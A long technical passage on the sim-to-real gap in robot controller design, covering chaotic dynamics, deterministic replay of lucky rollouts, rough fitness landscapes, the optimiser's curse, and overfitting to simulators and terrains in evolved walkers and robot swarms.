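Even a perfect simulator would not make real chaos predictable. If an engineer can place a robot to within a tenth of a millimetre and λ is 5 per second, after 1.4 seconds the robot may be ten centimetres from its simulated position and just as far from where it was at the same moment in its previous trial. Similarly, Wang and colleagues argue that where the motion is chaotic, fluctuations in scores come from the system itself and not just from numerical or sampling error.

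Chaotic motion can still score well. Young and Pugeault found that Dreamer V3 controllers kept a pole balanced on a cart while the cart and pole moved chaotically within a high-scoring region. They therefore calculated a separate exponent for the reward. It was negative for the balancing task, so small disturbances did no lasting damage to the score. It was positive for the walker and the cheetah, which is dangerous when an algorithm has selected the controller by its score.

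### Replaying a lucky run

Most simulators can run deterministically, giving results identical to the last digit when the starting state, program, hardware and commands are the same. Suppose an evolved walker stumbles in its third second and would recover from only one in fifty slightly different versions of that stumble. If its rollout happens to be the lucky one, every repeat gives the same distance, so repeating the rollout cannot reveal the luck. An algorithm that copies its best candidates unchanged, as Taylor and Massey's did, can keep this walker for the rest of the search.

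The digits may change because computers round after each addition, which can make the result depend on the order of the sum. In single precision, starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may not use the same order each time, and Shu and colleagues warn that this can alter a trajectory when the same program runs again. Just moving the lucky walker to another computer could make it fall.

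Video games demonstrate this more cleanly because researchers can switch the determinism off. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. In the standard research version of its games, every game began in the same state, and the same joystick commands always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits this. It stores the command sequences it has tried in a tree, with their scores. It then replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random command in case another branch is better. Because the result never changes, it needs to try each branch only once.

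Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" to remove the determinism. At every time step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous command instead of carrying out the new one. They trained both the Brute and DQN, a neural network that chooses commands from the screen image, with and without this change.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
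|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five deterministic games. In an earlier comparison with a different scoring protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores barely changed. For this reason, *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, turns on sticky actions by default.

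Random starting states are a weaker remedy because, as Machado and colleagues point out, the game is still deterministic after the start, so programs like the Brute continue to do well. A robot simulator with a handful of starting postures would have the same problem, since a controller could succeed by repeating a separate lucky run for each posture.

The Brute was designed to memorise, but agents can also evolve to memorise without being designed to. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, tested agents that had evolved on the deterministic games. Replacing 0.5% of their commands with random ones drastically reduced their scores. Agents that had evolved with 0.5% of their commands randomised scored lower in the deterministic games but tolerated disturbances better.

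None of these failures required chaos, because a single mistimed command in a game can lose the player a life. In a walking robot, the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small differences grow, determines how soon a similar timing error affects the outcome.

### Fixed commands and feedback

A controller that issues commands based on elapsed time, without using sensors, is the robot's equivalent of a memorised joystick sequence. The two-number walker from the first section works this way, as do many other evolved walkers. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* notes that evolved controllers use sensory feedback less often on legged robots than on wheeled ones. In *Leveraging Evolutionary Algorithms for Feasible Hexapod Locomotion Across Uneven Terrain* (2022), for example, a six-legged robot evolved a fixed gait that carried it over random steps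 and box-shaped beams in simulation. The researchers left testing on a physical robot to future work.

Feedback can cancel the growth of small differences. If a deviation δ grows at a rate of λδ, and the controller senses it and pushes back at a rate of *k*δ, then

dδ/d*t* = (λ − *k*)δ

With λ = 5 and *k* = 8 per second, a deviation shrinks by 95% every second. The gait is then a stable cycle, meaning that the body returns to the same repeating motion after a small disturbance.

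A stable cycle is also possible without sensors. A damped pendulum given a regular push settles into the same swing wherever it starts. Springs, friction and damping can stabilize the motion of a robot with fixed commands in the same way.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this on a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs between its motors and limbs. Their controller moved each joint along a sine wave, with one speed for the half-cycle when the leg swings forward and another for the half-cycle when it pushes. It had fewer than 25 adjustable parameters, which CMA-ES tuned in simulation. They compared it with a neural network that received the joint positions and velocities and was trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

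In simulation, the neural network, which used feedback, reached 0.81 metres per second, against 0.55 for the sine waves, which were fixed commands. On the physical robot, the neural network's speed fell to 0.04 metres per second, while the sine waves' speed fell only to 0.36.

Raffin and colleagues attribute this result to the neural network's rapid, jerky commands, which the simulation allowed because it left out the dynamics of the motors. The result is not evidence that the network was chaotic. The sine waves also had some help from lower-level feedback, since a standard control loop adjusted the torque to bring each joint to its commanded position. When the team applied random pushes to robots in other simulated tasks, the controllers with fixed commands lost performance.

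A little feedback may be enough for a controller to work outside simulation. *CPG-RL* (2022) describes a controller for a four-legged robot whose only information from its surroundings was which feet were touching the ground. It worked on the physical robot even though the researchers had trained it without simulated noise or varied physics. Young and Pugeault's walkers, however, were chaotic even with full feedback. To judge how fragile a gait is, an engineer needs to know whether disturbances shrink, which can't be determined just from knowing what sensors the robot has.

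Young and Pugeault also tried to reduce the exponents. During training, they penalised Dreamer V3 when several of its predictions of the same future disagreed. For the walker trained to stand, the exponent fell from 0.169 to 0.065 per step, and the score hardly changed. For the walker trained to walk, it fell only from 0.161 to 0.141. Most of the controllers remained chaotic, but in four of six tasks they were more robust to sensor noise.

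### Rough fitness landscapes

Chaos also affects the search. A fitness landscape plots fitness against the controller's parameters, with good controllers at the peaks. A slight change to a parameter slightly changes the first command, and the difference then grows as a difference in starting posture would.

Metz and colleagues varied the parameters of a neural network controlling Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, along one random direction and plotted the score. The curve was smooth for short rollouts but became increasingly jagged as the rollouts got longer. Averaging the score over several random versions of the controller's actions smoothed the curve considerably.

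They focused mainly on methods that calculate a gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, by multiplying together the effects of every time step. If each step amplifies a difference by 10%, a hundred steps amplify it nearly 14,000 times. The variance of the gradient therefore grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. Methods that use only the scores, such as evolutionary algorithms, can do better here because they don't compute this product.

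Wang and colleagues showed how rough a landscape can become. They studied tasks that go on for ever, in which each step counts a little less than the one before, by a discount factor γ. If λ, now measured per step, is greater than −ln γ, trajectories separate faster than the discounting can hide. The best general guarantee for the score *J* is then

|*J*(θ) − *J*(θ′)| ≤ *C* |θ − θ′|^α,  α = −ln γ / λ

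where *C* is a constant and θ and θ′ are two nearby sets of parameters. On a smooth landscape α would be 1, so halving the change in the parameters would halve the largest possible change in the score. With γ = 0.99 and the walker's exponent of 0.16, α is about 0.06. Halving the largest possible change in the score would then require a parameter change some 70,000 times smaller. Such a landscape can be fractal, with new peaks and valleys however far one zooms in.

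In experiments with randomly chosen controllers, Wang and colleagues found that the landscape of a single pendulum was smooth. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum, they estimated α at about 0.43. The landscape of a one-legged hopper was nearly a straight line at γ = 0.8, where only the first few steps counted much, but very jagged at γ = 0.99.

Evolutionary rollouts usually end after a fixed time, and Wang and colleagues note that the score is then smooth in principle if the dynamics are smooth. But with λ = 5 per second, a ten-second rollout can amplify a difference by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the smooth stretches would be far narrower than the gap between neighbouring numbers in double precision. Contacts also mean that the dynamics are not smooth.

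The type of controller also matters. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted landscapes around the best solutions for simulated walkers, hoppers and runners, with rollouts of 1 to 20 seconds. When CMA-ES chose a separate motor torque for every time step, the landscapes had more peaks or more noise as the rollouts got longer. When the solution was a neural network that responded to the body's state, the peak was almost perfectly round.

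Later work examined why reinforcement learning still often succeeds on these landscapes. According to *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), random variation in a controller's actions during training smooths the landscape, removing the finest peaks and leaving the broader slopes. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) suggests that methods that learn the whole range of possible scores, not just the average, may have a similar effect.

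The 2024 work found that in some tasks, such as flying a quadrotor, the best controller sits on a narrow spike in the landscape that blurring removes. This may not matter for a controller that has to work on a real robot, because worn motors and measurement errors would move it off the spike anyway. An evolutionary algorithm can blur the landscape by averaging each candidate's score over several varied rollouts, but it has no protection against spikes if it scores each candidate in a single deterministic rollout.

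### Evidence from evolved gaits

Direct evidence that evolved gaits depend on chaos is scarce. Hausknecht and Stone's evolved agents played video games. Young and Pugeault measured chaos in walkers trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used random controllers. The 2019 landscapes include solutions that CMA-ES found, but a jagged landscape is only indirect evidence of chaos. None of these studies measured the Lyapunov exponent of an evolved gait and showed that the gait's score vanished when a late decimal digit changed.

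The case therefore rests on a fairly short inference. Simulated walkers can be chaotic, a deterministic simulator repeats a lucky run exactly, and selection keeps whatever scores well. How often this happens remains unknown. Raffin and colleagues' sine waves are a reason not to assume it always happens, since they came from an evolutionary algorithm and kept about two thirds of their speed on the physical robot. A regular gait like theirs is probably less at risk than a tumble or leap that happens once in a rollout, because a badly unstable gait would have many strides in which to fail.

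### Searching for gaits with chaos

Chaos can also help a robot find a gait that does not depend on chaos. Shim and Husbands (2012), in *Chaotic Exploration and Learning of Locomotion Behaviors*, gave each joint of a simulated robot its own pair of artificial neurons that produced a rhythm. At first, the joints exchanged no signals and influenced each other only through the body, because moving one limb changed what the sensors at the others detected. Such a system has several stable rhythms, which may make the robot waggle on the spot, turn in circles, or move forward.

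A single parameter controlled how chaotic the neurons were, and it changed continuously with a measure of performance, such as forward speed. While the robot performed badly, the parameter stayed high and the motion shifted from one rhythm to the next. When performance reached the desired level, the parameter fell to zero and the robot settled into the rhythm it had found. Connections between the joints then became active and stored the pattern. If the robot was damaged, its performance dropped and the search began again.

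In *Incremental embodied chaotic exploration of self-organized motor behaviors with proprioceptor adaptation*, Shim and Husbands (2015) made the process more like evolution. After each period of exploration, the system adjusted how strongly its motor neurons responded to the sensors in the muscles. Like a mutation, this changed the available rhythms slightly but kept most of their properties, and the search continued from there. They tested the method on a simulated swimmer and a simulated four-legged robot.

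The chaos in this method ends before the robot settles on its gait, whereas a lucky evolved walker can walk only if the same chaotic run repeats every time. But a stable rhythm protects only against small disturbances. Cheney's soft robots also vibrated across the ground in a regular cycle, which drew its energy from a contact error in the simulator.

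## Why selection favours simulator errors

Energy from a contact error and a lucky run of chaotic motion both raise a controller's score without making the real robot walk any further. Selection favours such gains because an evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring controllers, and controllers that the simulator overestimates are more likely to be among them. This is true even if such gains are rare and the simulator underestimates controllers as often as it overestimates them.

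### The highest of a thousand scores

Write the simulated fitness of controller *i* as

*S*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ + *E*ᵢ

where *T*ᵢ is the distance the controller would cover on the real robot and *E*ᵢ is the simulator's error for that controller. Selection acts on the sum, so a millimetre of error counts as much as a millimetre of walking.

Suppose 1,000 controllers would each make the real robot walk exactly 500 millimetres. The simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 millimetres, so a controller picked at random scores 500 on average. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 824 millimetres in the simulator but still makes the real robot walk only 500.

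A longer search makes this worse, even though the simulator is no less accurate. The best of 10 such controllers scores about 654 millimetres, and the best of a million scores about 986.

Real controllers differ in ability, so selection also finds some true improvement. If *T* and *E* are independent and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations *σ*_T and *σ*_E, the share of the winner's lead over the average that comes from error is

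*σ*_E² / (*σ*_T² + *σ*_E²)

If the standard deviation is *σ*_T = 50 millimetres for true walking distance and *σ*_E = 100 millimetres for simulator error, error accounts for 80% of the winner's lead over the average score. The winner of 1,000 controllers then scores about 862 millimetres in simulation but walks about 572 in reality. The best walker in the population would have managed about 662, but it probably lost because its simulator error was ordinary.

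The bell curve is a conservative assumption, because simulator exploits are often rare and large. If a bug added a metre to the score of one controller in 1,000, someone who tried a few controllers by hand would probably never see it. A population of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of containing a controller that triggers it, and a search of 30,000 rollouts, like the longest of Taylor and Massey's, would almost certainly find it. The algorithm would then fill the next generation with copies and variations of that controller.

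### What repeated rollouts can average out

Part of the error changes from one rollout to the next, for instance because the simulator adds random sensor noise or varies the starting posture. The rest is fixed: the same controller gains the same advantage from the same faulty contact every time. If the fixed part has standard deviation *σ*_B and the random part *σ*_N, averaging *m* rollouts leaves an error with variance

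*σ*_B² + *σ*_N² / *m*

If *σ*_B = 60 and *σ*_N = 80 millimetres, which together give the standard deviation of 100 in the first example, the winner scores 824 millimetres with one rollout per controller. With 16 rollouts each, the winner's average is about 705. Unlimited rollouts would lower it only to about 694, and the robot would still walk 500.

Rerunning only the winner takes less computation but can mislead. In the single-rollout case, new rollouts of the winner would average about 617 millimetres. An engineer who saw the score drop from 824 to 617 might conclude that the luck was gone and that 617 was the true figure.

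Gains from consistent simulator errors also build up over the generations, because a mutated copy of a controller that exploits a contact error usually exploits it too, and some copies do so more effectively. A mutated copy of a controller that scored well by luck has to be lucky again. In a fully deterministic simulator, though, retesting the same controller under the same conditions reproduces even a lucky score.

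### The optimiser's curse and simulation optimisation bias

Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018) brought the idea into robot learning in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*. They cite a 1989 proof by Hobbs and Hepenstal that errors in estimated coefficients make the solutions of linear optimisation problems look too good.

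Let *ξ* stand for one setting of the simulator's uncertain physical parameters, and *J*(*θ*, *ξ*) for the expected score of controller *θ* under that setting. For a chosen controller *θ*_c, Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimisation bias as

*G*(*θ*_c) = max E[*J*(*θ*, *ξ*)] − E[*J*(*θ*_c, *ξ*)] ≥ 0

where E averages over all settings and the maximum runs over all controllers. *G* is therefore the performance an engineer gives up by using *θ*_c instead of the best controller.

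The 2019 paper by Muratore, Gienger and Peters uses the same name for a different quantity, *b*, the excess of the winner's training score over the best true score. The engineer's disappointment is the sum of *b* and *G*. In the example with unequal walkers, the winner scores 862 in training but has a true score of 572, so the disappointment is 290 millimetres. Of this, 200 is exaggeration (*b*, or 862 − 662) and 90 is the loss from choosing the wrong controller (*G*, or 662 − 572). In the example where all the controllers are equally good, *b* is 324 and *G* is zero.

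Nobody knows the best controller, so Muratore and colleagues estimate *G* by comparison. Their algorithm trains a candidate on a sample of physical settings. It then makes several copies, continues training each on a fresh sample, and measures how far each copy outperforms the candidate on that fresh sample. A large improvement means that the candidate was fitted too closely to its original sample. Because each copy is tested on the settings it was trained on, the estimate of *G* tends to be too high. If the estimate's upper confidence limit exceeds a chosen threshold, the algorithm trains a new candidate on more settings. The method needs a great deal of simulation to train the copies, which are never used on a robot.

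Like *b*, this estimate misses an error that all the settings share. The researchers tested this limit with a simulated robot arm that had to balance a ball at the centre of a plate. They trained controllers in one physics engine, Vortex, and tested them in another, Bullet, after matching the two as closely as they could. The learned controllers did worse in Bullet, though those trained on varied physics lost less performance than one trained on a single setting. A classical controller did well in both engines. The researchers had calculated it from the equations of motion, so it also relied on a model, but no search had selected it for its score in Vortex.

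### Averaging over neighbouring controllers

Some search methods are less likely to settle on a controller whose score depends on exact parameter values. One is the form of evolution strategy that Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, studied. It scores a cloud of controllers scattered around a central set of parameters *θ*, then moves the centre towards the better ones. It therefore maximises

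*F*(*θ*) = E[*f*(*θ* + *σε*)]

where *f* is the fitness of a single controller, *ε* is random noise from a standard bell curve, and *σ* is the fixed width of the cloud.

A bell-shaped peak in the fitness landscape shows the effect. If the peak has height *H* and width *w*, and the controller has *d* parameters, a cloud centred on the peak gains on average only

*H* · [*w*² / (*w*² + *σ*²)]^(*d*/2)

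Suppose a controller with 20 parameters can gain 300 millimetres from a simulator error on a peak as narrow as the cloud. The gain averages 0.3 millimetres over the cloud. A sound gait that adds 200 millimetres on a peak ten times as wide averages about 181 millimetres. The evolution strategy would therefore move towards the gait, even though an algorithm that selects the best individual would pick the error.

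Lehman and colleagues tested for this difference with a simulated humanoid that had to walk quickly without wasting energy. Its controller was a neural network with about 167,000 weights. They trained networks with three methods until each scored about 6,000, a standard threshold for a competent gait. The methods were the evolution strategy, with a cloud width of 0.02; a genetic algorithm, which kept the best 5% of its individuals and mutated them; and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows the gradient of the reward.

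They then took ten networks from each method and made 1,000 copies of each network with small random changes to the weights. They ran every copy 100 times and compared the median copy with the original. The evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their score than networks from either other method. The genetic algorithm's networks were the most fragile, even when the changes were no larger than its own mutations, which were about a ninth as large as the evolution strategy's. The genetic algorithm also used about 62 million rollouts, compared with one million for the evolution strategy.

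The comparison somewhat favours the evolution strategy, because the larger changes in the test were the same size as those it had trained on. A wide cloud also has drawbacks. On a simple test landscape where fitness rose along a narrowing path, a wide cloud stopped partway because too many of its members fell off the edges. On a doughnut-shaped landscape, the cloud settled over the hole, where its members scored well on average but the controller at its centre scored nothing.

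A controller that tolerates changes to its weights may not tolerate changes to the physics. A contact error that rewards almost any rapid shuffle forms a broad fitness peak, which averaging over neighbouring weights would barely lower. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether their networks would also withstand noise in the environment. CMA-ES protects even less, because it can shrink its sampling distribution until a narrow peak becomes attractive again.

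### Neural networks and ready-made behaviours

The search can also find more simulator errors when the controller can produce more, and more varied, behaviours. A controller that can only walk at different speeds cannot exploit an error that throws the body into the air when two limbs clap together. In a doctoral thesis, Francesca compares this with the trade-off between bias and variance in machine learning. A flexible model can fit its training data closely but may also fit the noise. Restricting the model makes it miss some real patterns but generalise better.

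The best evidence comes from swarms of e-pucks, two-wheeled robots seven centimetres across. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared two automatic methods of designing their controllers on aggregation and foraging tasks. EvoStick evolves the weights of a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds. It keeps the best 20 of 100 networks in each generation and fills the other places with mutated copies of them. AutoMoDe-Vanilla assembles a controller from six ready-made behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or moving towards light, and six conditions for switching between them. Each controller can use at most four behaviours, with up to four switches leading out of each.

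EvoStick scored higher in simulation, but Vanilla did better on the robots. The two methods also used different search algorithms, so Francesca and colleagues built FnnStick, which combined EvoStick's neural network with Vanilla's search algorithm. They tested ten controllers from each method on the robots, and FnnStick matched EvoStick at aggregation and did worse at foraging. Vanilla's advantage therefore did not come from its search algorithm.

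*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test of nine ways of evolving neural networks, including EvoStick, two versions of CMA-ES and four versions of NEAT, an algorithm that evolves the network's connections as well as its weights. The baselines were Chocolate, a successor to Vanilla with a stronger search algorithm, and a random walk in which each robot drove straight until it met an obstacle and then turned.

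In the five tasks, the robots had to gather on one of two black patches, gather on a home area, carry imaginary food to a nest, enter a shelter, or pass through a gate in the right direction. Each method produced ten controllers per task, using 200,000 simulated runs per design, and the researchers tested every controller on 20 physical robots. All the methods trained with sensor noise and varied starting positions.

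In simulation, the neural networks beat the random walk and generally matched Chocolate. On the robots, all nine neural-network methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The few differences among the nine in simulation disappeared. Chocolate's performance dropped much less than theirs, and the random walk's hardly changed.

Hasselmann and colleagues take the random walk's stability as a sign that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the networks had overfitted to it. But a simulator's accuracy can depend on the behaviour being simulated. In their videos, simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck. The random walk turns away from obstacles, so this error would affect it less than a network that had evolved to push past them.

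Flexibility also depends on more than the number of parameters. EvoStick's network has 50 weights and the CMA-ES version with a hidden layer has 353, yet both lost most of their advantage on the robots. A person who understood the robot wrote Chocolate's behaviours, so they contain knowledge as well as restrictions, and the experiments do not separate the benefits of the two. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) found that EvoStick's controllers crossed the reality gap better on a different robot, the Mercator, than on the e-puck, for which EvoStick was designed. How much a flexible controller loses therefore also depends on the robot and its simulator.

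### What restrictions cost

The most extreme restriction leaves so few possible controllers that the engineer can list them all. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca and Birattari, 2016) describes a swarm whose robots had one sensor, which detected only whether another robot was straight ahead. A controller consisted of two wheel speeds for each of the two readings, which gave 194,481 possible controllers. The researchers simulated them all and ran the best one 30 times on 40 physical robots. Choosing the best controller in simulation still rewards exploiting simulator errors, but such a small set contains few controllers that can do so in elaborate ways.

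Few tasks are simple enough for that. Ready-made behaviours make more tasks possible, but Hasselmann notes in a doctoral thesis that writing them takes expertise in swarm robotics, which evolving a neural network does not. These behaviours also limit what the swarm can do. *AutoMoDe-Mate* reports that earlier modular methods had difficulty arranging robots in space, and it introduces a specialised method that outperformed both Chocolate and a neural-network method on three such tasks. Each new kind of task may therefore need new behaviours from an expert.

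An engineer can also limit how often a walking robot's controller changes its commands. A controller that issues four commands a second cannot drive a joint back and forth more than twice a second. In the earlier example of a twitching swimmer, Euler's method added more energy than the water removed only above about 2.3 swings a second, so a controller with this limit could not exploit the error through its commands alone. A springy joint could still vibrate by itself between commands.

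Lowering the command rate also slows the controller's reactions. If small disturbances grow exponentially at a rate of 5 per second, they become 3.5 times as large between commands at 4 commands a second, but grow by only 13% between commands at 40 a second. A command rate low enough to prevent twitching may therefore be too low for the controller to recover from a stumble.

Another option is to leave the command rate alone and subtract a penalty for abrupt changes from the fitness:

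fitness = distance − *p* · Σ(*u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁)²

Here *u*ₜ is the motor command at step *t* and *p* sets the size of the penalty. For swings of equal size, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the frequency, so a joint that moves ten times a second incurs about 25 times the penalty of one that moves twice a second. But a rapid twitch one fifth as large incurs no more than the slow swing, and Sims's swimmers gained thrust by twitching small parts. Raising *p* would deter smaller twitches, but it would also discourage quick recovery steps, and if *p* is high enough, the best controller stands still.

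Raffin and colleagues' smooth sine waves were slower than the neural network in simulation but nine times as fast on the physical robot. This gives a rough idea of how much smoothness could help, but the two controllers also differed in other ways, so the result does not measure the effect of smoothness alone.

Stopping the search early is a simpler restriction that gives the algorithm fewer chances to find simulator errors and refine ways to exploit them. Hasselmann and colleagues consider it promising for neural networks but say that a reliable method needs more research. Stopping too soon also means missing real improvements.

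### Testing in a second simulator model

If a winning controller's score depends on errors in one simulator, the controller should also do worse in another simulator with different errors, even if the second is no more realistic. Ligot and Birattari (2020) tested this in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, using a simulator model they call a pseudo-reality in place of the real world.

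Ligot and Birattari's models A and B ran in the same simulator and differed only in noise. Model B had three times as much noise in the wheel speeds and 18 times as much in the light sensors, and its robots failed to locate a neighbour 90% of the time instead of 85%. Ligot and Birattari chose these values by trial and error to reproduce the earlier result, in which EvoStick outperformed Vanilla in simulation but did worse than Vanilla on physical robots.

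Ligot and Birattari found that controllers can lose performance when they move from one simulation model to another, even when the second model is not more complex. The reality gap is usually explained by reality being more complex than the simulator, but this result suggests that greater complexity is not essential. To check that the result did not depend on their choice of second model, they also tested controllers in many models with noise levels sampled at random around those of the first, and performance dropped again.

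Ligot and Birattari (2022) later asked, in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, whether a pseudo-reality could predict how a controller would perform on physical robots. They collected 1,021 controllers that 18 design methods had produced for 45 tasks, all designed in model A and tested on e-pucks. They measured each prediction's error as the square of its relative difference from the real score, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by as much as the real score itself.

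| Type of controller | Median error, model A | Median error, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | almost 26 | 1.0 |
| Ready-made behaviours | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Human designs | 0.08 | 0.06 |

An error of 26 means that model A typically predicted about six times the real score for the neural networks. Model B was far closer, though still off by 100%. For the other controllers, the choice of model hardly mattered.

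Model B was less useful for choosing between similar controllers. Within a family, such as neural networks, both models identified the better controller in only about 45% of pairs. In pairs from different families, such as a neural network and a human design, model B identified the better one 67% of the time, against 51% for model A. An engineer can therefore use a second model to detect that neural networks are doing suspiciously well, but not to reliably pick out the best network.

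### Too simple or overfitted?

Model B might have made better predictions because it was more realistic, in which case controllers designed in it should do better on robots. To test this, Ligot and Birattari designed 80 controllers, half in each model, with EvoStick and Chocolate on two tasks. They then ran each controller on 20 e-pucks and measured how much of its simulated score it lost.

| Method | Designed in model A | Designed in model B |
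|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |

The small differences between the models are well within the uncertainty. Model B predicted well only while no algorithm had used it for selection. The example of 1,000 equal walkers shows why. Model A's score for its winner is off by 324 millimetres. If model B's errors are as large as model A's but unrelated to them, the same controller scores about 500 millimetres in model B, which is its true distance. If an engineer selects in model B instead, model B's score for its winner is also off by 324 millimetres.

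Two models usually share some errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner from model A scores about 662 in model B, so testing in B misses half of the exaggeration. Models A and B had the same walls and contact physics, so comparing them could not show that real robots get stuck where simulated ones slide. This may be one reason model B's predictions for neural networks were still so far off.

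Ligot and Birattari conclude that the design methods overfit whichever model they use and that model A did not cause the problem. Their results support the first conclusion, but they compared two sets of noise levels, neither clearly closer to reality, so they did not test whether a more accurate simulator would help. Smaller errors leave selection less to exploit. In the example, halving every error would reduce the winner's exaggeration from 324 to 162 millimetres, although extending the search from 1,000 controllers to a million would raise it again to 243.

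Hasselmann and colleagues warn that corrections based on the failures of particular controllers may not help with other tasks or robots. They favour more robust design methods but think better simulators are worthwhile too. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in a 2018 project, varying the simulated physics was not enough to get a controller working on a real four-legged robot. The engineers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then varied only what remained uncertain.

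## Controllers fitted to one terrain

A controller can become as closely fitted to one terrain as to a simulator's errors. If every rollout uses the same terrain, selection favours any movement that works there, including one that would fail if a single bump were a few centimetres further on.

In *Co-evolving morphology and control of soft robots using a single genome*, Tanaka and Aranha (2022) evolved simulated soft robots on a five-by-five grid of cells, some of which could swell and shrink. Each genome produced one neural network that laid out the body and another that controlled it. The algorithm ran for 250 generations of 128 robots. In one task, the robots had 600 time steps to travel as far as they could over very uneven ground.

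The robots soon evolved to jump, as they had on flat ground, and many flew over most of the obstacles. Tanaka and Aranha used the same course in every run and every generation, so the robots could make jumps that always landed in the same place and then jump again from there.

These robots had sensors for their own orientation and for the shape of the terrain beneath them, but selection on a fixed course does not favour controllers that use them. For example, a controller that jumps whenever its sensors detect a rise would get the same score as one that jumps 3.2 seconds after the start, if that is when the robot always reaches the rise. Sensors can also help a controller fit the course, because a reading that occurs in only one place acts as a landmark. Tanaka and Aranha did not try the robots on another course, so it is unclear how much the jumps depended on this one.

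Testing a controller on new obstacles can show whether it has learned a general response or only memorised specific ones. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) describes a learned controller for four-legged robots that coped with gaps almost 50% wider than those in its training. A controller that had only memorised jumps could not have done this. In simulation, however, the robots tended to fail when they met an obstacle off-centre, because the controller mainly moves the feet forwards, backwards, up and down.

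### Bumps, friction and footfalls

A gait can fit the bumps in a terrain without storing a map of them. If the bumps are 20 centimetres apart and the robot's step is also 20 centimetres long, a foot that starts in a hollow lands in a hollow every time. On ground with bumps 22 centimetres apart, the landing point shifts by 2 centimetres per step, and after five or six steps the foot comes down on a crest.

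A foot slips when its horizontal push exceeds the Coulomb limit on friction. Faster gaits usually push harder, so selection for speed tends to favour gaits that come close to the limit. A gait that pushes with 0.7 times the load works on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.8 but slips at 0.6. Higher friction can also disrupt a gait, for instance one that needs a foot to slide.

In *Quadruped Sim*, Shepherd summarises simulations that isolate this effect. A two-legged robot and a four-legged robot walked on flat ground in the PyBullet simulator, with friction coefficients from 0.05 to 0.95. Shepherd replayed the same motor commands at each setting. When the friction changed, the robots left their usual path and sometimes slipped, turned right round or collapsed. Even when they stayed upright and moved forward, they walked less steadily. The same problem appeared with three evolutionary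 algorithms, so it was not specific to one of them. The summary gives no figures for how much friction has to change before a gait fails.

A gait can also be fitted to the moment each foot touches down. If the floor is one centimetre lower than expected, a foot descending at 0.2 metres per second lands 0.05 seconds late. If the controller still starts a quarter-second push on schedule, the foot misses the first fifth of it. The other legs then carry more of the load, and the body may turn. A controller with contact sensors could delay the push until the foot lands, but this would gain it nothing on a floor that never varies.

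### Six terrains and a five-cell robot

In *Robustness for Free*, Daly, Casper and colleagues (2023) measured how well evolved gaits worked on terrain they had not evolved on. The simulated two-legged robot consisted of five soft square cells, or voxels, in three columns. Each column expanded and contracted following a sine wave. Five numbers described a gait: the wave size and frequency, which all the columns shared, and a separate timing for each column.

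The team built six terrains. One was flat. Three had rows of triangular spikes half a unit tall and one, two or four units wide. If the triangles were symmetrical, their sides sloped at about 45, 27 or 14 degrees. Another terrain had lopsided teeth 1.5 units wide, and the last was a valley that sloped upwards on both sides of the starting point.

On each terrain, Daly and colleagues ran two algorithms 30 times. CMA-ES searched only for the fastest gait. The other was a quality-diversity algorithm, which keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type. It sorted gaits by how much the robot's diagonal changed in length ("squish") and how much its body tipped back and forth ("wobble"). Ten levels of each made a grid of 100 places, and a new gait replaced the gait in an occupied place only if it was faster. The finished grid is called an archive. Each run had 2,000 rollouts of 25 simulated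 seconds.

The team then tested the evolved gaits on the other five terrains without further evolution. They tested the fastest gait from each CMA-ES run. For each quality-diversity run, they tested every gait in the archive and recorded the best speed.

CMA-ES was substantially faster on the training terrain in every case because it used all its rollouts to optimize speed. Its gaits usually lost much of that advantage on new terrain, and Daly and colleagues call the drop substantial for almost every pair of terrains. The best speed in the archives changed much less and often rose, especially on flat ground. Archives evolved on the narrowest spikes lost speed only in the valley.

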